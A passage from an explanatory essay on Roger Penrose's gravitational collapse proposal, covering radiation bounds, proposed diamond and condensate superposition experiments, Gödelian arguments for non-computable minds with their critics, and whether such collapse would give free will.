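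Diósi's model is still viable if R₀ is larger than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, but if R₀ is too large, visible objects would collapse too slowly. *On the effectiveness of the collapse in the Diósi-Penrose model* tests this on a square sheet of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, 25 micrometres wide, which is about the smallest thing the eye can make out. A superposition of the sheet in two places 100 micrometres apart would last about three seconds or more whatever the value of R₀, while the eye needs only a hundredth of a second to register the sheet. This calculation uses the larger of two numerical factors found in the literature, and with the smaller one the superposition would last more than a minute. So the model already fails, strictly speaking, to keep every visible object in one place. A sheet ten times wider does collapse quickly enough if R₀ is below about 10⁻⁴ m, so that is a reasonable,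 if somewhat arbitrary, upper limit. Radiation detectors would have to become at least 10¹⁶ times more sensitive to search the whole range up to that limit.

A large R₀ makes the model much less appealing. The original version needed only G and ħ, whereas Donadi and colleagues complain that the new length has no connection to gravity or to the size of anything in the material. McQueen does not find this worrying, since experiments that determine a constant also connect it to physics. So far, though, experiments have only ruled out some values of R₀.

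Other versions change the random influence that causes collapse. All three searches assume "white" noise, which is equally strong at every frequency. If the noise were weaker at high frequencies, matter would emit fewer X-rays and gamma rays, and large bodies could still collapse. Curceanu and colleagues accept this possibility but insist that anyone who uses it must specify the noise and check it against tests at lower frequencies. One such test, based on heat leaking into very cold equipment, sets a lower limit on R₀ of 4.6 × 10⁻¹² m, which is just too low to exclude Penrose's value for germanium. Noise of this kind also makes collapse slower than in the standard model, so the graphene sheet's superposition would last even longer.

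### Penrose's reply

Penrose accepts the Gran Sasso result and counts it in favour of his backward picture. In his retro-causality paper, he attributes the heating in Diósi's model to the jump in the state at each collapse. In his own picture, classical reality follows the surviving branch smoothly from the start, so there are no jumps and no heating. He also argues that heating would slowly increase the masses of celestial bodies, which precise measurements of their motions make unlikely.

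Ivette Fuentes, a physicist at the University of Southampton who works with Penrose on experiments, points out that the Gran Sasso experiment did not directly test his prediction. Penrose predicts that a massive body in a superposition will collapse, but the detector was one big mass that was not in a superposition. Curceanu and colleagues agree with her. The experiment was still a fair test of Diósi's model, in which matter radiates whether or not it is in a large superposition.

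Penrose's reply works best for his own example, a body with two well-separated positions. Each branch already has its own spread of momentum, and removing one branch leaves the average energy unchanged. Explaining this requires no backward influence. The heating in Diósi's model comes instead from the sharpening of position within a branch.

The state of a nucleus vibrating in a germanium crystal is one continuous spread about 5 × 10⁻¹² m wide, without separate left-hand and right-hand branches for collapse to choose between. If collapse confines the nucleus to a narrower region, the range of its momentum must grow. Even if we say that the nucleus was in the narrower region all along, a later measurement could still find the extra momentum. Penrose therefore needs a rule by which such states either don't collapse or collapse without becoming narrower. He suggests that the states that survive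 collapse are stationary. This might lead to such a rule, because an undisturbed nucleus in a cold crystal is already close to a stationary state, but he has not worked it out.

McQueen notes that the reply lacks exact mathematics, but thinks it reasonable for Penrose to wait for better concepts, since the exact models have had problems with radiation and relativity. Those problems are a good reason to keep looking for a theory, but they don't show that it will be free of heating. Penrose's backward picture avoids conflict with the Gran Sasso result only because he has no equation from which anyone could calculate the radiation, and for now he assumes that there is no heating.

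Gravitational collapse without heating seems possible in theory. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes a model in which a body's gravitational effect on itself causes the collapse. The process is deterministic and involves no noise, so charged particles don't diffuse or radiate. But the model doesn't involve backward influence, so it doesn't support Penrose's explanation. Because the model is deterministic and nonlinear, it is also open to Gisin's argument that such changes to quantum theory generally allow faster-than-light signals.

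### Putting a heavy body in two places

In a direct test, experimenters would put a body in a superposition of two places, wait, then bring the branches back together and look for interference. If the body had collapsed in the meantime, they would see none. Ordinary decoherence also removes interference, so the body must be heavy enough for Penrose's collapse to happen first.

Existing superpositions are too light, too narrow or too brief to test Penrose's proposal. Experimenters have put single rubidium atoms, each with a mass of 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ kg, into superpositions half a metre across. *A Spin-Based Pathway to Testing the Quantum Nature of Gravity* (Bose, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2025) also lists molecules of about 2,000 atoms, with a mass of 4 × 10⁻²³ kg, in superpositions 266 nanometres across. By Penrose's formula, such a molecule would take around 50,000 years to collapse. Physicists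 have also put the vibrations of diamonds into superpositions that involve about 10⁻¹⁰ kg of carbon, but the displacement was only 10⁻¹¹ m and the state lasted about 10⁻¹² seconds.

Using a heavier object does not by itself make a test much stronger. *Probing gravity-related decoherence with a 16 μg Schrödinger cat state* (2023) uses a vibrating 16-microgram crystal, about four million times as heavy as the water drop that should collapse in 0.08 seconds. It sets a lower bound on R₀ in Diósi's model of only 10⁻¹⁷ m, a hundredth of the size of a proton. Simply measuring how warm the crystal was gave a bound twelve times stronger.

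Three proposals aim at the range where Penrose's collapse should occur:

| Body | Mass | Separation | Time the superposition must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny mirror | about 10⁻¹² kg | at most about 10⁻¹² m | 0.002–0.013 seconds |
| Caesium condensate | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg | about 2 micrometres | about 2 seconds |
| Diamond | 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁴ kg | about 100 micrometres | about 1 second |

Penrose and three colleagues proposed the mirror experiment in 2003. A photon enters an interferometer, and on one of its two possible paths it pushes the mirror, so the mirror enters a superposition of having moved and not moved. If that superposition collapses, the photon's interference disappears. Experimenters have built versions of this apparatus, but Howl and colleagues warn that a separation of a trillionth of a metre between the mirror's two positions may be too small to show the effect.

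Howl and colleagues prefer a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms share a single quantum state. They would put a ball of 4 × 10⁹ caesium atoms, 1 micrometre in radius, into a superposition of being entirely in a left-hand trap and entirely in a right-hand one. Experimenters have already made superpositions of condensates half a metre apart, but each atom was in a superposition of its own, which is much easier to achieve. In the state that Howl and colleagues want, losing a single atom to a stray gas particle would reveal which side the rest were on. The atoms also collide with one another and with the few that are not part of the condensate. For the collapse to happen before these disturbances destroy the superposition, the experimenters would have to weaken the forces between atoms about a million times and cool the gas to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute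 zero. Others have reached half that temperature with a thin gas of sodium, and have made condensates of more than 10⁹ hydrogen atoms, but not in superpositions of this kind. By 2023, Penrose, Fuentes and the experimentalist Philippe Bouyer had raised $2 million for a condensate experiment. They needed another $4 million, and expected the work to take about five years once they had it.

Bose and colleagues, who include both Penrose and Fuentes, would use a diamond about a micrometre wide with a single magnetic defect inside it. The procedure is as follows:

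1. A microwave pulse puts the spin of the defect into a superposition of up and down.
2. A steep magnetic field pushes the diamond one way if the spin is up and the other way if it is down, so the diamond itself enters a superposition of two places.
3. Further pulses flip the spin and reverse the forces, which brings the two branches back together.
4. The experimenters read the spin. If the superposition lasted, repeated runs show interference, and if it collapsed, they don't.

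By Penrose's formula, a superposition of a 10⁻¹⁵ kg diamond would last about half a second on average, so only about 16% of the interference would remain after one second. At 10⁻¹⁴ kg, the lifetime is about a hundredth of a second, and no interference would remain. The experiment is very difficult because the diamond has to fall freely for about a second at an internal temperature near 1 kelvin, and the 10,000 or so stray electron spins on its surface would push it differently in every run unless a strong magnet lined them up first. As of September 2025, no one had yet put such a particle into a superposition.

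### Testing whether gravity is quantum

Bose and colleagues mainly want to find out whether gravity can entangle two diamonds, which is a different question from whether gravity makes one diamond collapse. The diamonds would be about 400 micrometres apart, each in a superposition of two places. If gravity obeys quantum theory, each branch of one diamond attracts each branch of the other by a slightly different amount, and the two diamonds become entangled. A purely classical field carrying the force between them could not entangle them.

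Seeing entanglement would count against Penrose's formula, because the diamonds would have stayed in superposition for longer than it allows. Howl and colleagues point out that it wouldn't rule out every modification of quantum theory, since collapse could still set in at some other scale. Failing to see entanglement would settle much less, because gravity might be classical, the diamonds might have collapsed as Penrose predicts, or some stray electric force might have spoiled the experiment. Penrose claims only that a superposition of gravitational fields can't last, not that gravity is always classical, so even on his view light enough bodies could in principle become entangled. A single body is better for testing collapse, because it doesn't need to be protected from a partner's electric forces.

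### Looking for the backward influence

Ohanian (2013), in *On an Atom-Interferometer Test of the Speed of Collapse of Wavefunctions*, proposed an experiment to test the Hellwig–Kraus rule, under which a measurement changes the state along its past light cone. Gratings split a beam of sodium atoms into two parallel beams 3 metres apart, each ending at a detector, and every atom is in a superposition of the two beams. On the ordinary view, this superposition lasts until the detectors respond. Under the Hellwig–Kraus rule, it ends earlier, by up to 10 nanoseconds, the time light takes to cross between the beams. A laser crosses both beams just in front of the detectors, and the atoms scatter some of its light towards a strip of film between the beams. Ohanian expects interference fringes on the film if the atoms are still in superposition, which would refute the rule, and no fringes if they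 have already collapsed.

The experiment would be difficult, because the interferometer it copies had beams only a couple of millimetres apart, and sodium takes about 16 nanoseconds to re-emit light, longer than the whole period under test. There is also a problem with the reasoning. After an atom scatters a photon, the state of the two is

(|atom left⟩|light from left⟩ + |atom right⟩|light from right⟩)/√2.

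The atom's position now records which beam the light came from, and such a record removes the fringes even if nothing has collapsed. Standard quantum theory therefore also predicts no fringes on the film, consistent with Finkelstein's proof that the Hellwig–Kraus rule and standard theory agree for all local measurements. The absence of fringes would not support the rule, and their presence would contradict both the rule and standard theory.

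Even a better version of this experiment might not test Penrose's proposal. He holds that both branches of a single body remain in quantum reality until the collapse, so any interference between them should last as long as it does on the ordinary view.

Penrose has also said in an interview that LARES, a spherical Italian satellite covered with reflectors, might be used to test the backward effect. He has not published a design, so it is unclear what the satellite would measure or how the result would differ from what standard quantum theory predicts.

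Experiments with gravity are more promising, because gravity might break Penrose's rule that one can confirm a quantum state but not ascertain it. In the theory that Fedida and Kent develop in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, a sensitive enough detector could read a state approximately from its gravitational field without disturbing it. They suggest several tabletop experiments that could distinguish their theory from quantum gravity. If one of these showed that gravity reveals quantum states in this way, Penrose's account would lose the restriction that prevents paradoxes. If a test mass moved *before* the collapse, and always towards the side where a superposed body later turned up, that would be evidence for a settled past. Penrose's paper doesn't predict this, and it won't happen if each branch has its own gravitational field.

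### Results that would count against Penrose

The clearest refutation of Penrose's lifetime formula would be a single diamond of 10⁻¹⁴ kg that stayed in two well-separated places for a full second and still showed complete interference. Even with the value of the disputed numerical factor that gives the longer lifetime, the formula predicts collapse about 80 times sooner than that. Penrose could still propose a different formula, but he would have to give up the argument that led to this one.

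If the interference disappeared, he would have to show that gravity was responsible. The rate of ordinary decoherence depends on factors such as gas pressure and temperature, which an experimenter can vary, but gravitational collapse should continue at the same rate however good the vacuum is. That rate should also depend on the object's shape. Howl and colleagues calculate that for some separations a flattened body collapses sooner than a sphere of the same mass and volume, so comparing the two could distinguish Penrose's collapse from other kinds.

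A confirmed signal of collapse radiation would also count against Penrose's view, even though it would support the idea of gravitational collapse in general, because it would favour Diósi's random jumps over a classical reality that is always smooth.

None of these results would test the backward influence. A diamond that collapsed at the predicted time would look the same whether the outcome was settled then or when the superposition began. To make the difference testable, Penrose would need to predict a measurable departure from ordinary forward collapse.

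## Whether collapse could be neither computable nor random

In standard quantum theory, the outcome of a collapse is purely random, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Penrose hopes for a deeper theory in which a law determines the outcome but no computer could calculate it. He wants this because he believes that human understanding achieves something no computer can. A process that is neither mechanical nor random is at least conceivable, although people often assume that whatever isn't mechanical must be random.

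### A deterministic universe that no computer could predict

A process is deterministic if its earlier state and the laws fix its later states. It is computable if an algorithm, a finite list of exact instructions, could work out those later states. In *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, Penrose (2012) counts anything a Turing machine could carry out as an algorithm. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which has unlimited time and memory. Penrose rejects calling whatever a physical object does "computation", because every physical system would then be computable by definition.

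In *Shadows of the Mind*, he separates determinism from computability with a toy universe based on polyominoes, shapes made of equal squares joined edge to edge. Some sets of polyominoes can tile an infinite plane without gaps or overlaps, and others can't. Dominoes can. A ring of eight squares around an empty one can't, because no copy fits into the hole. A simplified version of the toy universe works like this:

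1. Put all the finite sets of polyominoes in a fixed order: S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on.
2. The universe contains a single lamp, and time passes in ticks.
3. At each tick the universe moves on to the next set. The lamp turns green if that set can tile the plane and red if it can't.

The rule fixes the lamp's colour at every tick, so chance plays no part. But Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every set of square tiles with coloured edges, whether the set can tile the plane. Solomon Golomb extended the result to polyominoes. If a set can't tile the plane, a program that tries to cover larger and larger squares will eventually find one it can't cover. If a set can tile the plane in a repeating pattern, a program can find the repeating block by searching. But some sets tile the plane only in patterns that never repeat, and for these neither search ever ends. Wolfram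 Science's *Polyominoes* shows such a set, which Penrose announced in 1994.

The result concerns the lamp's endless history. Some program prints the right colours for the first thousand ticks, because a program can print any one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, but it is difficult to know which list is correct.

| Process | Do the laws fix what happens next? | Could an algorithm calculate it? |
|---|---|---|
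| A planet's orbit in Newton's theory | Yes | Yes |
| The tiling universe | Yes | Not in general |
| Endless tosses of a fair coin | No | No |

Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to predict because tiny errors in the starting data grow quickly, so a simulation produces plausible weather but not the weather that actually occurs. Quantum systems are different, Penrose points out, because even a perfect simulation of the Schrödinger equation would give only a set of alternatives and their probabilities. He wants a new law that selects one of the alternatives.

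### From Gödel's theorem to new physics

Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem in a course at Cambridge in 1952–53, and it turned him against the idea that the mind is a computer. The philosopher John Lucas published a similar argument in 1961. Penrose's version goes on to physics:

1. For any sound algorithm that proves mathematical statements, meaning one that proves only truths, there is a true statement it can't prove.
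2. Anyone who knows that the algorithm is sound can see that this statement is true.
3. So mathematicians do not rely on an algorithm that they could know to be sound.
4. Nor do they rely on one whose soundness they couldn't know. Mathematical understanding is therefore non-computable.
5. Understanding comes from the physical action of the brain, so some physical action is non-computable.
6. The known laws of physics are computable, except that they give only probabilities for collapse. The non-computable action must therefore enter there.

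Turing's version of the theorem makes the first two steps easy to check. Some computations never halt. For example, a program that searches for a whole number that isn't the sum of four squares will run for ever, because no such number exists, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, calls a statement that a particular computation never halts a "P-sentence".

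In a numbered list of all programs, let C_q(n) be the qth program running on the number n. Suppose A is a sound algorithm for establishing P-sentences, so that A(q, n) halts only if C_q(n) never halts.

- A(n, n) is a computation on the single number n, so it must be one of the numbered programs, say program k. Then A(n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n).
- Now let n be k. A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
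- If A(k, k) halted, C_k(k) would never halt, because A is sound. But they are the same computation, so this is impossible.
- Therefore C_k(k) never halts, and A never establishes this.

A person who follows the proof knows something that A cannot establish, but only if the person also knows that A is sound. Critics generally accept step 3, which states this condition, and begin to object at step 4.

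### Whether we could know that our own algorithm is sound

In *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* (1995), Hilary Putnam says that experts in mathematical logic had long rejected Lucas's argument and that Penrose's has a similar gap. A program could match everything mathematicians can prove, yet be too complicated for anyone to see that it is sound. Putnam imagines one as long as the New York telephone book. Each rule that mathematicians consciously use might be obviously sound, but nobody could tell from the code that the program follows only those rules. Putnam says Penrose considered programs simple enough to understand fully and programs too long to write down, but overlooked those in between.

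Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, adds that a simulation of a brain need not look like a set of axioms and rules. Scientists might study brains, discover which program describes us, and infer that it is sound because we are. Gödel's theorem does not limit what they could learn this way, because their evidence would come from outside the program.

Penrose has two answers to objections of this kind. One is that mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing", so they must be able to know their own methods. The other is that an unfathomable algorithm would have no plausible origin. He argues that natural selection could have favoured a general ability to understand, but not skill in advanced mathematics, which was useless to our remote ancestors. If engineers instead produced the algorithm by some learning process, they would know that process, even if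 the algorithm was too complicated to follow.

However, an engineer could understand every step of the learning process that produced a program and still have no proof that the program is sound, meaning that it never asserts a falsehood. The point about evolution is also incomplete, because a general ability to understand could be an algorithm. Penrose needs Gödel's theorem, or some other argument, to exclude that.

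In a 2016 debate, Penrose surprised the computer scientist Scott Aaronson by proposing to drop Gödel's theorem and rely on evolution alone. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson replied that claims that something couldn't have evolved have a poor record in biology. He also doubted that people can simply see which systems are consistent. He is very confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and thinks standard set theory seems consistent too, but he has no idea whether it would remain so with a certain very strong axiom about infinite sets added. A computer could make the same fallible guesses without contradicting Gödel's theorem.

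Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but says they can correct them, and that his argument concerns what people can understand in principle. If even ideal mathematical reasoning were unsound, he says, all of science would be in trouble. Putnam replies that a program that imitates people who correct their mistakes must be able to retract its conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. He also objects to the move from actual mathematicians to ideal ones. The question of what ideal mathematics would be like concerns standards of reasoning, and it wouldn't matter to physics if no program captured them. This second objection is a serious difficulty for step 5, which needs a conclusion about actual brains.

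The logician Solomon Feferman finds computational models of the mind extremely implausible, but thinks Penrose's argument does nothing to support this view. His *Penrose's Gödelian argument* lists technical errors in Penrose's book, though he doesn't think these alone undermine the book's conclusion. His more important point is that there are several ways to learn that a Gödel sentence is true. Penrose emphasises understanding what the axioms are about, but logicians can also prove that one system is consistent if another, more trustworthy system is.

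Feferman also recalls that Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could settle. Gödel thought the first alternative more probable, but on philosophical grounds. Penrose would have to rule out the second to draw the conclusion he wants from the theorem.

### Penrose's second argument

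Chalmers finds a stronger argument near the end of the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, one that doesn't require anybody to inspect a program. Put in terms of a mathematician and a formal system F, a precisely stated set of axioms and rules, it goes as follows:

1. The mathematician supposes that F captures all her mathematical reasoning.
2. She trusts her reasoning, so she concludes that F is sound. Let F′ be F with the added premise "F captures my reasoning". On her supposition this premise is true, so F′ is sound as well.
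3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But she has just established that sentence using only her own reasoning and the added premise, which is exactly what F′ contains. So F′ can prove it after all.
5. This is a contradiction, so F doesn't capture her reasoning. The same holds for any other system.

Chalmers blames the contradiction on the mathematician's certainty that she is sound, an idea he developed with Daryl McCullough. Suppose a sentence G is true exactly when she does not believe G. If she believed G, she would also be aware of believing it, and so would hold contradictory beliefs. She can work this out, so if she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she doesn't believe G. But that conclusion is equivalent to G, so she now believes G and has contradicted herself. The contradiction arises without assuming that she is a computer,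 so rejecting that assumption doesn't remove it.

Penrose replies that his argument requires her to trust only her P-sentences. He imagines a being that asserts all the true P-sentences and no false ones. It could trust its own assertions without contradiction, because for a being that isn't a computer, "I do not believe G" is not a P-sentence.

This answers Chalmers but weakens step 2. Adding a true premise to a fully sound system keeps it sound, but adding one to a system that is sound only about P-sentences may not keep it sound about them. Feferman gives an example, against another passage of the book, that shows why. It adds the false axiom "the standard axioms are inconsistent" to the standard axioms of arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is still consistent, and a consistent system of this kind proves only true P-sentences. The example then adds the true statement "the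 enlarged system is consistent". This implies that the standard axioms, which are part of that system, are consistent too, which contradicts the false axiom and so makes the system inconsistent.

Penrose could say that the mathematician's reasoning is sound about other statements too, including "F captures my reasoning". But then she trusts her own reasoning about much more than P-sentences, and Chalmers's contradiction may arise again.

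### From mathematicians to the laws of physics

The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin argues that Gödel's theorem couldn't tell us anything about physics even if it showed that mathematicians don't follow algorithms, because physical theories are judged by whether they account for how bodies move. In *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995), he points out that a person can take in only a limited number of questions in a lifetime. A computer with a stored answer to every possible series of questions could therefore type exactly what Penrose would type, just as a list of colours can match the first thousand ticks of the tiling universe.

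Penrose was tempted to reply "be reasonable!" A big enough table could also reproduce astronomers' finite observations of the planets, but nobody thinks this prevents astronomers from discovering laws. The table that imitated a person would also be exponentially larger than the person, and whoever compiled it would need to understand mathematics to get the answers right. This reply is fair because physics rarely offers strict proof of anything, even though the table shows that behaviour can't strictly prove a mind to be non-computable.

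Penrose also expected that sensitive enough questioning would, in most cases, eventually expose a computer without understanding. Yet on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct the next day. The hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, so a machine working with a mathematician has now helped to establish a deep truth of the kind Penrose had in mind. But the proof uses a fixed formal system, and Gödel's theorem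 implies only that such a system misses *some* truths. One proof inside a system therefore can't refute Penrose's claim that people can, in principle, see truths beyond any system they know to be sound.

Maudlin's further objection, which is harder to answer, is that "computational" has two meanings. A process can be computational because it follows an algorithm or because a computer could simulate it. A planet's orbit is computational only in the second sense, because a planet doesn't calculate anything. A brain could likewise obey computable laws while its owner reached mathematical conclusions without following an algorithm.

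A program that simulated every particle in Penrose's brain would contain rules about particles, not rules of inference. To use Gödel's theorem against it, Penrose would have to prove that all its mathematical answers were true, even though it would have more lines of code than his brain has particles. Giving him a larger brain wouldn't help, because simulating that brain would take a different and longer program. Penrose again answers that people could know the process that produced such a program, but that doesn't show that they could prove the program sound.

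If the argument that minds aren't computers did work, it would show equally well that they aren't tiling universes. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*, apply it to what Turing called an oracle machine, a computer with an extra operation that no ordinary computer can perform, such as reporting whether any given program halts. The tiling universe could supply such reports, because one can translate the question of whether a program halts into a question about tiles and wait for the lamp to show the answer. But an oracle machine can't answer every question about whether oracle machines halt, and one can repeat Gödel's reasoning for it and for every more powerful oracle machine.

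Penrose accepts this consequence and concludes that understanding is "something very mysterious". Copeland and colleagues think it reduces the argument to absurdity. Penrose wants a physical theory of the mind, but the argument implies that the mind is not any physical system that someone specifies.

Step 6 also depends on the assumption that non-computable physics could enter only at collapse. Copeland and colleagues describe two proofs that suggest otherwise. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that an ordinary wave equation can turn computable starting data into non-computable results. In 2015 three other researchers proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible quantum material, whether it has a gap between its lowest energy and the next. Neither proof involves collapse. But nobody knows whether the required starting data occur in nature, and the materials in the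 later proof are highly artificial. Copeland and colleagues conclude that non-computable physics is a serious possibility, but that there is no evidence for it yet.

Aaronson sees no compelling reason to doubt that a Turing machine, perhaps with a source of random numbers, could simulate all of physics to any desired precision. He also asks how non-computable physics would explain consciousness, since a device that could tell which programs halt seems just as robotic as an ordinary computer. Hameroff and Penrose treat non-computability as established by Gödel's theorem, writing in 2014 that understanding "must derive from some 'non-computable' effect". But Penrose calls his reasons for expecting a non-computable theory of quantum gravity "far from conclusive".

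### Random outcomes and the Born rule

Maudlin took Penrose to mean that non-computability affects when collapses happen. If the times were random, he argued, mathematicians whose conclusions depended on them would disagree with one another. Since mathematicians mostly agree, their conclusions can't depend on the timing. Penrose answered that he meant non-computability affects *which* alternative survives. In his account, when a superposition of many protein arrangements in the brain reaches the gravitational threshold, one arrangement survives, and the result could change the strength of connections among thousands of neurons at once.

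Maudlin's argument also applies to this choice if the Born rule governs it. In an endless series of collapses, each with two equally likely outcomes, the sequence of outcomes is almost certain to be non-computable. Each endless sequence has probability zero, and there are only as many algorithms as there are whole numbers, so the computable sequences together have probability zero. Ordinary quantum theory therefore already produces non-computable outcomes, and Penrose would not need a new law to obtain them.

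But outcomes of this sort can't make a non-computable problem solvable, though they may save time. Suppose that a machine with a coin has a better than even chance of answering each question of some kind correctly. A machine without a coin could work through the possible sequences of tosses and choose the answer that more than half of them lead to. That answer would always be right, so an algorithm could answer the questions without the coin.

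To be useful, collapse would have to favour correct answers. A brain might be considering whether a certain computation halts, with "yes" and "no" equally weighted in superposition. If the correct answer survived 60% of the time, an experimenter who tested the brain on 1,000 questions with known answers would expect about 600 correct collapses. The Born rule predicts about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. If half the correct answers were "yes", the totals of "yes" and "no" could still match the Born rule, but the departure would be obvious once the experimenter compared each result with the correct answer.

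Existing experiments don't exclude such an effect, because Penrose expects it only where a superposition reaches the gravitational threshold with little disturbance from its surroundings. But like other departures from the Born rule, it could allow faster-than-light signals, because Alice could influence a distant particle entangled with her brain by choosing which questions to consider. Penrose would need a law that prevents this, perhaps by making the effect disappear whenever the brain is entangled with something outside it.

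Collapse outcomes could look random and still contain answers to uncomputable questions. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Ω, as the probability that a computer running a randomly chosen program will halt. The binary digits of Ω pass every statistical test that a computer could carry out, yet anyone who knew the first n of them could work out which programs up to n digits long eventually halt. If a law made collapses follow these digits, the outcomes would appear to obey the Born rule but would be neither random nor computable. This would not help Penrose, because the time needed to extract the answers grows faster than any computable function of n, so no brain could use them.

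Penrose doesn't expect an experiment to detect non-computability directly. He compares it to determinism, which physicists attribute to Newton's theory because the mathematics implies it and the theory passes other tests. Physicists could accept a non-computable theory of collapse in the same way, but he acknowledges that nobody has yet discovered one.

### Whether backward influence would make collapse non-computable

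In a 2023 interview Penrose suggested another source of non-computability, saying that consciousness "could be non-computable because it's retroactive". He didn't explain why being retroactive would make something non-computable, and in general it doesn't. In a world with ten kinds of weather, for example, each day's weather might have to fit a rule that involves both the day before and the day after. Given the weather on the first and last days of a month, a program could list every possible sequence for the days between and keep those that satisfy the rule. This would be slow, but it would work even though later days help to determine earlier ones.

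Backward influence can produce non-computability if it comes from an unlimited future. Suppose a lamp is green today if a computer started now will eventually halt, however long that takes, and red if it will run for ever. The computer's later behaviour determines the lamp's colour, and no algorithm could predict that colour for every program, so anyone who could see the lamp would have an oracle for the halting problem.

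Penrose's backward influence is much more limited. Each collapse settles the past only as far back as the start of its own superposition, which is 0.08 seconds for the micrometre water drop. If matter obeys computable laws until the collapse, a computer could simulate each alternative during that time, leaving only the survival of one alternative to explain. Penrose's rule that one can confirm a quantum state but not ascertain it would also prevent anyone from reading the result early, which was possible with the lamp.

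To make the connection, Penrose would need an equation for how the surviving alternative depends on later events, and a proof that no algorithm could reproduce that dependence. He would also have to show that a brain could use the result to reach true conclusions. The 2025 paper keeps the Born rule, so a past that collapse settles retroactively would be as random as the outcome of an ordinary collapse.

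## Whether such a collapse would give free will

Hameroff and Penrose differ a good deal on free will. Hameroff wrote in 2012 that Orch OR "can rescue conscious free will" from several threats, including determinism, the worry that people only do what their genes, surroundings and past experience made inevitable. He answers that conscious choices are organised collapses, which he describes as "neither random nor algorithmically deterministic".

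Penrose has never claimed that such a collapse would give free will. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, had called his ideas on free will confused. Penrose replied in 1996 that *Shadows of the Mind* had done little more than raise the issue, and that he was "not at all sure what my views on the subject actually are". He thought a scientist could work with understanding, but that there was little useful to say yet about free will. In Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017), the interviewer asked whether he was making the case for free will, and he said "Not quite". The journalist who interviewed him in 2023 reported that he isn't much concerned with whether choices are free, though he believes people make them consciously. The 2014 paper by Hameroff and Penrose offers only "a semblance of free will", in a passage about the timing of consciousness.

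### The argument and an example

Neither man sets the argument out in steps, but Hameroff's remarks on determinism amount to this:

1. A choice is free only if no algorithm acting on past causes fixes it.
2. No algorithm acting on past causes fixes the outcome of an objective reduction.
3. A conscious choice is the outcome of an objective reduction in the brain.
4. So conscious choices can be free.

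Meeting the condition in step 1 would remove one obstacle to free will, but there may be others. The argument therefore does not show that such a collapse would give free will.

Suppose that Nora has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and then wins a ticket to a concert on the same day. By Friday night she has gone over her reasons and still feels torn. Suppose also that Orch OR is right, and that microtubules in her brain enter an equal superposition of two patterns, one that would lead her to keep the promise and one that would lead her to go to the concert. The superposition collapses and she keeps the promise. Finally, suppose that night is replayed 1,000 times, each time starting with everything in the universe exactly as it was just before the superposition formed.

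| What governs the collapse | Result of 1,000 replays | Could a computer have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|
| A computable law | She keeps the promise every time | Yes, given the starting state |
| Chance, with Born probabilities | She keeps it about 500 times | Only the odds |
| A non-computable law without chance | She keeps it every time | Not by any general method |

### Whether freedom requires the absence of an algorithm

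Compatibilists, who think free will is compatible with determinism, reject step 1. On a typical version of their view, Nora acts freely if she keeps the promise because she cares about her friend, nobody forces her, and she would have gone to the concert if she had cared about it more. All of this can be true under a computable law, even if a computer could have predicted on Thursday what Nora would choose on Friday. Maudlin's point about mathematicians supports this, since a brain can obey computable laws without its owner following an algorithm.

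Libertarians about free will believe that people have it and that it requires undetermined choices. They argue that Nora has no control over the distant past or the laws of nature, so if these together fix what she does on Friday, she has no control over that either. Compatibilists reply that a person controls an action when it depends on what she wants and thinks, as Nora's does.

The libertarian argument doesn't depend on whether the law is computable, so it applies just as well to a non-computable law without chance, under which Nora also keeps the promise in all 1,000 replays. Libertarians therefore find Step 1 too lenient, because it allows the past to fix a choice as long as no algorithm could calculate the result, while compatibilists find it too strict. Hameroff treats "algorithmic" and "inevitable" as if they went together, but in Penrose's tiling universe events are inevitable without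 being algorithmic, and the lamp there isn't free.

Non-computability might still protect people from prediction. Penrose noted in 1996 that many opponents of the computer model of the mind would be just as unhappy with any other mathematical law that determined their choices. He preferred to wait and see, and suggested that a sophisticated enough law might turn out "not to be so incompatible with our (feelings of) free will". This is reasonable as a remark about feelings, since people may feel freer if nobody can predict what they will do. But the protection is limited, because Nora's lifetime choices, like the lamp's first thousand colours, form a finite list that some program prints correctly.

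In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson presents a thought experiment against the idea that unpredictability makes a system free. He imagines a deterministic computer program that converses as well as a person. When two options are nearly equal, the program breaks the tie using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. Suppose nobody can predict those movements, even by giving odds. If intelligence and unpredictability were enough for freedom, the program would be free with the gerbil connected and would lose its freedom when someone unplugged the box.

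Aaronson considers this the most serious objection to his own speculative theory, in which freedom depends on this kind of unpredictability. He replies that the program and the gerbil are easy to separate, but a brain's intelligence and its unpredictability may not be. Hameroff could say the same, because in Orch OR memories and incoming signals shape the microtubule states that collapse. That would explain why nobody could separate the collapse from the rest of the brain, but not what the unpredictable part contributes to a good decision.

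### If the outcome is a matter of chance

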